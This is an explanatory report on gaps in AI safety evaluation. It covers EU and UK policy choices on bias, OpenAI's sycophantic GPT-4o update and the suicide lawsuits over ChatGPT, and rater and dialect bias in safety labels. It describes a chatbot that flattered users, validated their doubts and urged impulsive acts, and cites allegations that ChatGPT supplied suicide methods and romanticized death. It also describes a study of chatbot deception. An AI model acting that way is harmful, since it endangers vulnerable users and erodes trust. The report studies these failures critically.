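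CDT went through the four laws and found gaps in each. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only risks they can reduce through the design of their own system or by giving users adequate technical information. The firm in Lyon can't retrain a model it doesn't own. The third draft also didn't require the developer to tell such firms what it had done to detect bias in its training data. Many products built on a general-purpose model aren't high-risk under the Act, so most of these duties don't apply to them.

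The other laws leave larger gaps. GDPR covers personal data, and regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model. The Digital Services Act requires an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act doesn't require one.

CDT is an advocacy group arguing one side, and the law can still offer some protection where it doesn't require testing. A rejected applicant, for example, can still sue. But CDT argues persuasively that none of these laws requires the developer, who is best placed to test the model itself, to do so before thousands of firms build on it.

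The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, compared the models to car engines and said that regulators set safety standards for engines instead of certifying every vehicle built with them. In fact, EU regulators approve whole vehicles as well as engines, because a sound engine can go into a car with bad brakes. The corrected comparison works better, and it implies that the developer would check the model for general bias and the firm in Lyon would check its finished product.

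The Grok scandal shows when relying on another law can work. The Commission used the platform law to open its investigation in January 2026, because X is a very large platform and the same company makes the model. Hacker and colleagues call the episode a nearly perfect example of a risk created by combining a model with a platform. If a small company had released the same image editor as a separate app, the platform law's duty to assess such risks would not have applied. Even in Grok's case, the Commission opened its investigation a month after the images began to spread.

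### What companies have to show, and to whom

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission would be able to demand information, get access to a model or order a recall only from August 2, 2026. On that timetable, a company that left discrimination out of its evaluations during the code's first year risked criticism but no enforcement action under these rules.

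Companies' published frameworks show the effect of the code's compulsory list. OpenAI, which had earlier dropped persuasion, and xAI both added harmful manipulation in 2026. Neither had to be convinced that manipulation met its own criteria for severe harm, because the compulsory list already included it. Discrimination was taken off that list in March 2025, so companies would have to be convinced to include it.

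It is much harder to find out how companies have used the second route. They report their risk assessments to the AI Office, which has to protect commercially confidential information. CDT complained that the third draft had made publication the exception, whereas the second had encouraged it. So an outsider may be unable to tell whether a company tested for discrimination, decided that it didn't qualify, or barely considered it. Outside evaluators might not help much either. CDT noted that, under the third draft, they only had to assess the risks the company itself had identified.

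### A minister renames an institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In the launch announcement, it promised that the institute would explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

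Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle wrote that his department was already addressing those issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which aims for safe adoption of AI across the economy.

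This is one of the most openly stated omissions so far. Kyle named what the institute would leave out and who would deal with it, and he justified the priority by saying that AI's capabilities in areas relevant to national security had risen clearly over the previous 18 months. But he didn't compare the harm from bias with the harm from the risks he chose, or give a budget, timetable or target for either of the other programs.

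The other programs, as Kyle described them, also do a different job from the institute's. The institute tests the most advanced models before and after release, works with the companies that make them and can tell those companies what it finds. A program that helps people develop fairer tools might do a lot of good without examining an unreleased model from OpenAI or Google. Even if both programs had thrived, they would not have shown whether the next model discriminated unless somebody had also given them access to it.

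Compared with the EU, Britain moved the work further from the model. The EU's drafters at least left developers a duty to consider discrimination.

### What the security institute still studies

The AI Security Institute's research agenda is broader than its new name suggests. *Our Research Agenda* (2025) lists six areas. Four fit that name: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. The other two are societal resilience and human influence.

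Societal resilience covers what happens as people and organizations adopt AI widely, including overreliance on it, threats to jobs, and harm to health from unreliable answers. The team concentrates on sectors where people meet AI in ways they "cannot necessarily control or consent to", which is close to the idea of affected people. It plans to use interviews, case studies and field observations as well as quantitative data. The agenda describes this as a new activity for 2025, so the institute was expanding into society-wide effects in the same year that it gave up work on bias.

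The human influence team mostly runs laboratory studies with people. It looks at deliberate persuasion and deception, influence too subtle for users to notice, and people's one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots. It also plans to test whether asking AI for advice on health, relationships or careers improves or harms people's wellbeing, which matters a great deal for users in distress.

One of its studies is a game in which a detective tries to work out a target's gender through a text conversation. The target is told either to be honest or to deceive. People and a chatbot can play either role. Repeated rounds show how well the chatbot deceives people and reads their intentions, and whether some groups of people are easier to fool than others.

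That last comparison is also about unequal effects on different groups, though nobody calls it bias research. If the study found that a chatbot deceived older people twice as often as younger people, the institute could report this as a finding about manipulation. It would have less reason to check whether a model gives older people worse job advice. An institute that excludes a topic by name may therefore still study parts of it, depending on which team comes across them.

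The agenda lists three main considerations for choosing research: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse, and whether a government body is best placed to address it. Emotional dependence on chatbots fits these no more obviously than discrimination does. Both can affect millions of people a little at a time, and neither is an obvious threat to national security. It's therefore hard to explain the exclusion of bias by the institute's own criteria, and the minister's instruction is a simpler explanation.

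### What training explains and what politics explains

These two decisions are poor examples of the training account, which holds that technical training leads people to overlook social harms. Discrimination was in two drafts of the EU code before the drafters downgraded it, and Kyle named bias in a written statement. The institute has hired social scientists and plans fieldwork, so it hasn't abandoned research on people or society.

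The EU's drafters weren't all engineers, either, and three of the people leading their working groups knew about the harm. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, as chair of the group on governance and Anka Reuel as one of her vice-chairs. Reuel went on to lead the audit that showed how rarely launch reports cover social impacts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired the group on technical safeguards, had just led an international report that covered bias and privacy.

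Professional training may have had an earlier and less visible influence. The AI Act sets separate rules for models and the systems built on them, and it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. This resembles the algorithmic frame that Selbst and colleagues criticize in risk scores, where the evaluator looks at the tool without the people who use it. Lawmakers might have learned to draw the line there from technical advisers. But lawyers also have their own reasons to like such a line, since companies can tell in advance which side they are on. A history of who proposed the definition would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

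The EU case comes unusually close to isolating a single factor. In the less than three months between the second and third drafts, the chairs' education can't have changed, and the available tests can hardly have changed much. But the interpretation of the law did change, after 336 submissions on the second draft.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues think the drafters gave in to corporate interests. Their most direct evidence is a remark by an unnamed person at a workshop about reducing the requirements on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. This evidence is suggestive but thin, and it comes from opponents of the draft, one of whom had helped to write the AI Act. The chairs say they faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and they may sincerely have concluded that the Act didn't allow them to require more. The protest from the Act's own negotiators makes it harder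 to believe that the Act prevented them from requiring more, although courts give more weight to a law's text than to what its negotiators later say they meant.

The British decision is easier to explain because it was openly political. Ministers are supposed to set priorities for public bodies, so that doesn't make it a bad decision. Kyle wrote that the change matched what the public expected of the institute, though he cited no survey. He also paired bias with freedom of speech, which may be relevant. The two have little in common as testing problems, but either could quickly draw a government laboratory into a political argument.

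The treatment of child sexual abuse material shows how much the chosen category matters. Because it was a crime, Kyle listed it among the security risks that the British institute would work on. Fifteen days later, the EU's third draft put it on the optional list, since the drafters doubted that it was specific to the most advanced models. The harm was equally serious and equally measurable in both places.

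Governments can reverse either decision without retraining engineers. A future UK technology secretary could return bias to the institute's remit with another letter. In the EU, the AI Office could issue guidance that large-scale discrimination meets the definition of systemic risk, and companies that signed the code would have to interpret it accordingly.

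## ChatGPT and users in distress: a harm added after release

The EU and British decisions narrowed what evaluators had to look for. In October 2025, by contrast, OpenAI expanded the standard tests it runs before releasing a model to include emotional reliance on ChatGPT and mental health emergencies other than suicide. In April, it had released an update that did well in testing, then withdrawn it within days. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company.

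### The update that tested well

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The model was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

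OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies and reinforcing the ones that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor replies that agree with the user. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, though they included questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked with the model, and some of them said that it "felt" slightly off.

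Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked these testers to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI also had research projects on emotional reliance, but they weren't yet part of that process. So the company had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It relied on the numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

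The training account partly fits this case. Some technical researchers told Bo and colleagues that they distrusted qualitative evidence, and OpenAI's managers may have felt the same way. But the managers were persuaded by a measure of how much customers liked the product, and a company has commercial reasons to trust that measure whatever its managers studied. And the people who noticed the problem were OpenAI's own model designers.

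An A/B test is a poor way to find this harm, because people often enjoy flattery and because its results are averages. OpenAI's later figures imply that in a test with 10,000 users, about 7 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 15 would show signs of suicidal planning. Even if the new model harmed all of them, their ratings would hardly change the average. Some might give a thumbs-up, since a person with a delusion may welcome a reply that agrees with it.

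OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative. It also admitted that deeply personal advice hadn't been a primary focus, and said it had seen much less of this use even a year earlier. The recent growth in this use is a fair excuse for not testing it sooner, but a weaker excuse for overruling the testers.

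### A conversation in which every reply passes

Many tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users consist of one message and one reply. Fortune (2025) describes a study in which McBain and several co-authors consulted psychiatrists and psychologists, wrote 30 questions about suicide, and ranked them by risk. Three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six riskiest questions, but their responses varied when a high-risk question was slightly less direct. The test is easy to run and repeat, and it found a weakness. But a person in distress may have been talking to the chatbot for months before asking any of those questions.

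A model's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when somebody first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. Evaluators can catch this by testing longer conversations, because the failure appears in a specific bad reply.

A harm is harder to catch when none of the replies is bad. A student might talk to a chatbot every night for a month. In the first week she writes that her roommates laughed at her, and the chatbot says it makes sense to feel hurt. In the second she asks if she can skip a party, and it replies that everyone needs rest sometimes. In the third she says it understands her better than her friends do, and it thanks her and offers to listen whenever she likes. Then she asks for help canceling a weekly dinner with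 her sister, and it drafts a kind message. On the last night she writes that nobody would notice if she were gone. The chatbot responds with concern, gives her a crisis line and suggests that she talk to someone she trusts.

A grader who checked these five replies against a policy on self-harm would pass them all. But the student now has fewer people to turn to, and the chatbot helped her withdraw from them. The last reply would be an excellent answer to a stranger's first message. To detect the harm, an evaluator would have to follow the student instead of grading the replies, and find out whether she saw her friends and sister less than she had a month before. Lonely people may withdraw anyway, so the evaluator would also need a comparison group to show that the chatbot was responsible.

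### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the death of their son Adam. Their claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam details about suicide methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. The parents argue that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material.

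OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy and said Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Carrier Management (2025) reports that, according to the same filing, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly asked people for help and been ignored.

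Both sides' counts could be accurate. A test that gave a point for each referral would have recorded more than 100 passes. It wouldn't have shown what ChatGPT wrote in between, or whether another referral would have helped someone who felt that the people around him weren't listening. If the figure of 377 is right, OpenAI's software was detecting signs of danger, so the harder problem is deciding what to do next. OpenAI says it doesn't report self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private, and a user who expected a report might stop confiding in anyone.

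In February 2026, a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The cases involve adults as well as teenagers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48.

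The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, 2026. Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticized death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. Mathias died about six months after OpenAI widened its tests, so if the allegations are true, the wider tests did not prevent another case much like the earlier ones.

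No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths. One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which would require them to show that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. Separately, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

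State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also allege that it rushed out models without enough testing and used sycophancy to make people dependent. Suits like these could push companies to test more, but they could also lead them to publish less, because a reassuring test result might later count as a misleading claim.

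### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, estimates what share of users show signs of distress. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million weekly users reported in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

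| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People each week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people are in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million. OpenAI calls these conversations extremely rare, and as a share they are. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. That figure describes much the same problem as "over a million people a week", but it makes a test seem much less necessary.

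The estimates are rough because such rare cases are hard to count. Suppose 700 in every million users actually show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. OpenAI would then report a rate of 0.16%, more than double the true one. The company acknowledges this problem and warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

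The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT causes harm. Many of these people would be in distress without it, and some may have found it helpful. Nobody has measured how many deaths its replies cause or prevent, but at this scale even a small effect would matter. If they led to the death of one in 500 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning, that would be 2,400 deaths, enough to meet the standard of "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If they saved one in 500, the benefit would be just as large.

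### What OpenAI added, and what clinicians did

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 with the October 3 update. OpenAI already tested replies about suicide and self-harm. The new tests cover unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A language model grades the replies, as in OpenAI's older tests.

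More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with the work. Some wrote ideal replies, some advised on the company's approach, and some compared the October model with GPT-4o by rating just over 1,800 replies in total.

| Type of conversation | Acceptable replies, August GPT-5 (automated grading) | Acceptable replies, October GPT-5 (automated grading) | Reduction in undesired replies from GPT-4o to October GPT-5 (clinicians) |
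|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The August model did best on suicide, the only one of these harms that OpenAI was already testing for. This suggests that leaving a harm out of the tests makes a model handle it worse, though the three sets of conversations may not be equally hard. OpenAI also chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 27% doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed most people with psychosis.

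The clinicians found less improvement than the automated grading showed. On psychosis and mania, the automated scores imply almost 90% fewer bad replies in October than in August, while the clinicians found 39% fewer than with GPT-4o. The comparison with GPT-4o should have shown the larger improvement, since OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The clinicians may have rated different conversations. Or OpenAI may have used the same written guides to train and grade the model, so that its replies fit the guides better than they fit the clinicians' judgment.

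The clinicians didn't always agree with each other either. They reached the same verdict on 71–77% of replies, so an automated score of 92% looks more certain than the professional judgment it is based on.

OpenAI also built a set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to make the model fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. This tests whether safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer. The published results are for conversations in which the user asks for self-harm instructions, so they show whether the model still refuses after many messages, but not what happens to the imaginary student, who never asks for instructions.

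The test for emotional reliance might help her. OpenAI now trains ChatGPT to encourage people's relationships with others, so a grader would probably fail the reply that only thanked her for preferring it to her friends. But the draft message to her sister would still look like ordinary writing help.

### The users whom the averages hide

OpenAI's October results have no separate scores for teenagers, people with a diagnosis, or individual languages. An average can hide a serious failure in a small group. If a tenth of the test conversations came from teenagers, and the model failed 40% of those but only 5% of the rest, its overall score would be 91.5%, about the same as the October model's scores for psychosis and suicide.

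OpenAI used to specify one ideal way for ChatGPT to behave with everybody, and later added protections for users it knew were under 18. A test of those protections is only informative if ChatGPT identifies a 15-year-old as a minor when he doesn't give his age. The state attorneys general allege that OpenAI has not taken appropriate steps to find out whether its users are children.

The tests now cover psychosis, but they represent people who have it only through text that shows signs of illness. The clinicians who judged the replies know a lot about such patients, but a patient might notice different things, such as which reply would make them close the app. The published scores also don't show how often the model mistakes a true claim for a symptom. A model could score well by treating every strange claim as a symptom, and then tell a woman with a real stalker that she is probably just anxious.

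OpenAI's network of clinicians has worked in 60 countries, which should help with cultural differences. But good advice also depends on what help is available nearby. As of August 2025, OpenAI had started adapting its crisis resources for the United States and Europe and planned to do so elsewhere. A reply that refers someone to a hotline could pass the test in every country but be useful in only some.

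Experiments with users could fill some of these gaps. Bo and colleagues point to recent large experiments on emotional reliance and sycophancy, and the UK's AI Security Institute plans its own research on emotional bonds with chatbots. Such research matters because safeguards that sound helpful can backfire. Bo and colleagues give the example of explainable AI, whose developers assumed that explanations would help people make better decisions. Later studies found that they can make people rely on a system too much and decide worse.

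The same could be true of ChatGPT's reminders to take a break, which might help people stop or just annoy them. OpenAI could find out with a randomized trial, but the harm is too rare for most outside researchers to run one. A researcher would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in suicidal planning from 0.15% to 0.12% of users. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but far more people than a university could recruit.

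### What moved the boundary

Lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update and promised new tests in the spring of 2025, months before the Raines sued. When it launched GPT-5 in early August, it wrote that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. The evidence had changed by then. Millions of people had used the updated model, and within two days their reactions and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear.

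New testing methods do little to explain why OpenAI added this harm to its evaluations only after release. The October tests use the same kind of automated grading as the older ones, and OpenAI could run them on the August model as soon as it had written them. It had also been studying emotional reliance before April. Difficulty of measurement much better explains why the new tests still largely miss harm that builds up over months without any single bad reply.

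The lawsuits and the publicity around them probably made OpenAI move faster and do more. On the day the Raines sued, the company published its account of how safeguards can fail in long conversations, and said recent cases of people in crisis had led it to do so earlier than planned. A week later, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported on a 120-day plan to send some sensitive conversations to more careful models and strengthen protections for teenagers. OpenAI also introduced parental controls in the same period. But if it had been reacting only to the Raines' case, it might have concentrated on suicide, and instead it added two harms that its suicide tests didn't cover.

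There is less evidence that regulation mattered. The EU's code of practice lists public mental health only as an example for companies to consider, and the eight states sued almost a year after OpenAI published its new tests.

OpenAI explained in August 2025 that its first safeguards had prioritized acute self-harm over other kinds of distress, which is a sensible place to start. But it published this reasoning only after the gaps had become a public problem, and it had not said who would look after people with mania in the meantime.

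The courts may soon make it easier to tell how much the threat of lawsuits influences what OpenAI tests. If they rule that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, OpenAI will face less risk from product liability claims, but the evidence about distressed users will not have changed. If the company then kept extending its tests to teenagers and longer conversations, the threat of lawsuits would seem less important than it does now.

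## Whose judgment defines unsafe: raters, dialects and languages

The clinicians who checked ChatGPT's replies to people in distress sometimes disagreed about which were acceptable. Most safety tests rely on people with less training, and a majority vote usually settles their disagreements before anyone sees a result.

To build a typical test, a developer collects replies from a chatbot and pays people, called raters or annotators, to mark each one safe or unsafe. Three to five raters usually read each reply. The developer sets the reply's label by taking the majority verdict, or by averaging the scores and applying a cutoff. The developer then treats the label as the right answer and can use it to score later models, train a filter, or check whether an automated grader works.

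### How a majority vote loses a harm

Suppose 12% of raters belong to a group that a certain kind of joke targets. Nine in ten of them call the joke unsafe, compared with two in ten of everyone else. If a developer picks five raters at random, there is only a 14% chance that at least three will call it unsafe. If all five came from the targeted group, the chance would be 99%. Hiring more raters at random makes it less likely that a majority will call the joke unsafe. Out of 100 raters, about 28 would do so, and a majority almost never would.

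In a test with 50 such jokes, about 43 would be labeled safe, so a chatbot could tell those without losing points.

A developer who has five ratings for each joke could publish how they split without collecting more data. The convention is to discard the split, treating disagreement as noise around a correct answer. That makes sense when raters are deciding whether a blurry photo shows a stop sign, but whether a joke demeans somebody may have no answer independent of whom you ask. The training account fits this omission better than most, because nobody has to decide to leave the targeted group out.

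### What 123 raters made of 350 conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) kept the disagreements between raters. The team, mostly at Google Research, took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 American raters, aiming to balance age and race, and every rater read every conversation. They later dropped 19 raters for careless work. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a "yes" to any of them made the verdict unsafe. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

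In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Overall, 61 of the 104 raters called it unsafe, so a majority vote of the whole pool would have labeled it unsafe. A panel of five would be much less reliable. At those rates, five Black raters would reach a majority for "unsafe" 84% of the time, and five White raters 25% of the time.

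Such a wide split wasn't typical. Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, and found no clear overall difference between racial groups after controlling for gender, age and education. Differences did appear for some combinations of race and gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, though that estimate rests on at most 24 people. Adding a few raters from one group will therefore mostly change the labels of particular conversations, rather than make a test uniformly stricter.

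Google's in-house safety experts had also labeled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. A developer who replaced the experts with a majority vote of this diverse crowd would have judged more conversations safe. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd didn't know.

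Some disagreement among raters has little to do with values. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the DICES data to find simple rules that would reproduce each rater's labels. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something offensive, although the task was to judge only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting an offensive remark, which the instructions didn't clearly cover. Better instructions would fix the first problem, but the second requires someone to decide whether changing the subject is acceptable.

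Even so, most demographic groups flagged some conversations that the overall majority passed. The largest groups (women, Gen Z, White people and people with degrees) had views closest to the majority's. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labeling, concludes that majority votes typically default to a Western, White, male perspective. In DICES the majority vote leaned toward women's views, so the perspective it favors seems to depend on who is in the rater pool.

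With the usual three to five raters, nobody can tell whether a disagreement reflects different values or a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, cautions that when three raters split two to one, the dissenting rater may have misread the post. DICES avoided this problem by collecting about 25 times as many ratings as a five-person panel would. Few developers will pay for that many ratings on every test, so cost helps explain why group differences stay hidden.

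### Thirty groups look at 1,000 images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study of AI-generated images for a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, each a combination of gender, age and ethnicity, such as young Black women. The raters judged 1,000 images that people had earlier submitted as unsafe, and raters from 20 to 30 of the groups judged each image.

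The average differences were small. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest.

The researchers then simulated an ordinary safety test by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everybody else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that other raters would probably have passed. That is only 5–6%, and such cases are likely rarer outside this sample, because the team chose images on which earlier raters had split. But a developer who looked only at the average differences might conclude that it hardly matters which raters they hire.

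Three existing checks (two automated classifiers and raters trained in a safety policy) missed many images that the diverse raters considered harmfully biased. They generally did better on sexual images, and two of the three did better on violent ones.

The wording of the question also matters. The gap between Black and White raters shrank from 57% to 53% when raters judged how harmful *other people* would find the image. A test that asks raters to guess what would upset others may miss some of the harm they would have reported themselves.

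Having a language model imitate each group would be much cheaper than recruiting 637 people. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with one small model, but its scores had a correlation of only about 0.23 with those of the people it imitated, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models might do better.

A diverse pool of raters can still leave out the people a harm concerns. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image that a model generated from the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Young Latinx and South Asian men rated the image mostly harmless, while several other groups, including young Latinx women, rated it completely harmful. The researchers grouped raters by gender, age and ethnicity, so the scores don't show how people with schizophrenia judged the image.

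### A filter that penalized a dialect

Oesterling and colleagues suggest making a safety policy more inclusive by adding each underrepresented group's rules to the majority's. In their method, though, a rule can only change a label from safe to unsafe, so it wouldn't help people if raters were already flagging their ordinary speech by mistake.

Speakers of African American English are the best-documented example. Toxicity classifiers are programs that score how offensive a text is, often from 0 to 1. Social networks use them to find abuse, and evaluators use them to grade chatbots. Branford and Kraft point out that RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used safety benchmark, depends on a classifier called Perspective API.

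*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews how these classifiers came to penalize a dialect. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that raters had disproportionately labeled African American English as offensive in widely used collections of tweets. Classifiers trained on those labels learned the same association and were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect "offensive" as other tweets. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found bias against the dialect in all five datasets they tested. They warned that such systems would hurt the groups that abuse most often targets.

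When Sap and colleagues told raters the likely dialect of a tweet, the raters became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Without that label, the raters were missing information that the speakers could have supplied.

When a platform hides posts that score above a cutoff, a modest difference in toxicity scores can determine whether a post is hidden. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested one widely used classifier and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. Suppose a harmless post scores 0.30 in standard American English. If the average ratio held for this post, its African American English version would score 0.54, and a platform with a cutoff of 0.5 would hide only that version. If a classifier with this bias were used to score a chatbot's safety, the chatbot would lose points for answering in African American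 English, and its developer could raise the score by training it not to use the dialect.

The problem can't have persisted because it was hard to measure. Developers have more data for English than for any other language, and an evaluator can test for the problem by scoring the same message in two dialects. Researchers have published the results for years, but Silva and Oduro found that they published them as AI ethics research, so some people who write safety tests may never have seen them.

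### Newer systems and reclaimed words

Some more recent systems share the weakness. Developers often train chatbots with reward models, which score possible replies by how much people would like them. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English and frequently ranked text in the dialect lower.

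In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed and uses with pride or affection. They gave 300 social media posts to eight systems based on language models, four of them built for moderation. No system reliably agreed with members of the targeted communities, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed.

The written policies did not always cause the errors. The moderation system Llama Guard 3, for example, prohibits content that demeans or dehumanizes people because of characteristics such as race, which an affectionate word between friends doesn't do. Rewriting the policy might not help much. When the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions, the systems' explanations changed more than their decisions. The general-purpose models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1,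 date from around 2024, so today's best models may do better.

The labels in this study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), were also unreliable. They came from members of the communities, who agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, they scored 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The raters agreed least on the word the systems handled worst, so some of the systems' apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the raters. Only 21 people completed the task, and all came through networks for AI researchers, so a broader sample might agree more or less.

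HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences, gives firmer evidence because its cases are clearer. It includes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Sabadin and colleagues report that four models, two of them commercial moderation services, classified only about 18–40% of these sentences correctly. The same models were almost perfect on harmless swearing, so they could evidently learn that a rude word isn't always an attack if the training data contained enough examples.

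### When the test is in English

There are more than 7,000 languages, and developers have little data for most of them. Sabadin and colleagues describe two recent moderation models, one covering 17 languages and the other 119, but both rely substantially on machine translations of English safety data. Translation carries over the choices made in the original, so if the English data has no insults about caste, the Hindi version won't either.

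Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems, from a simple keyword list to two current multilingual models, in eleven languages. They used hateful and harmless messages that looked alike, so a system had to work out each message's purpose. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

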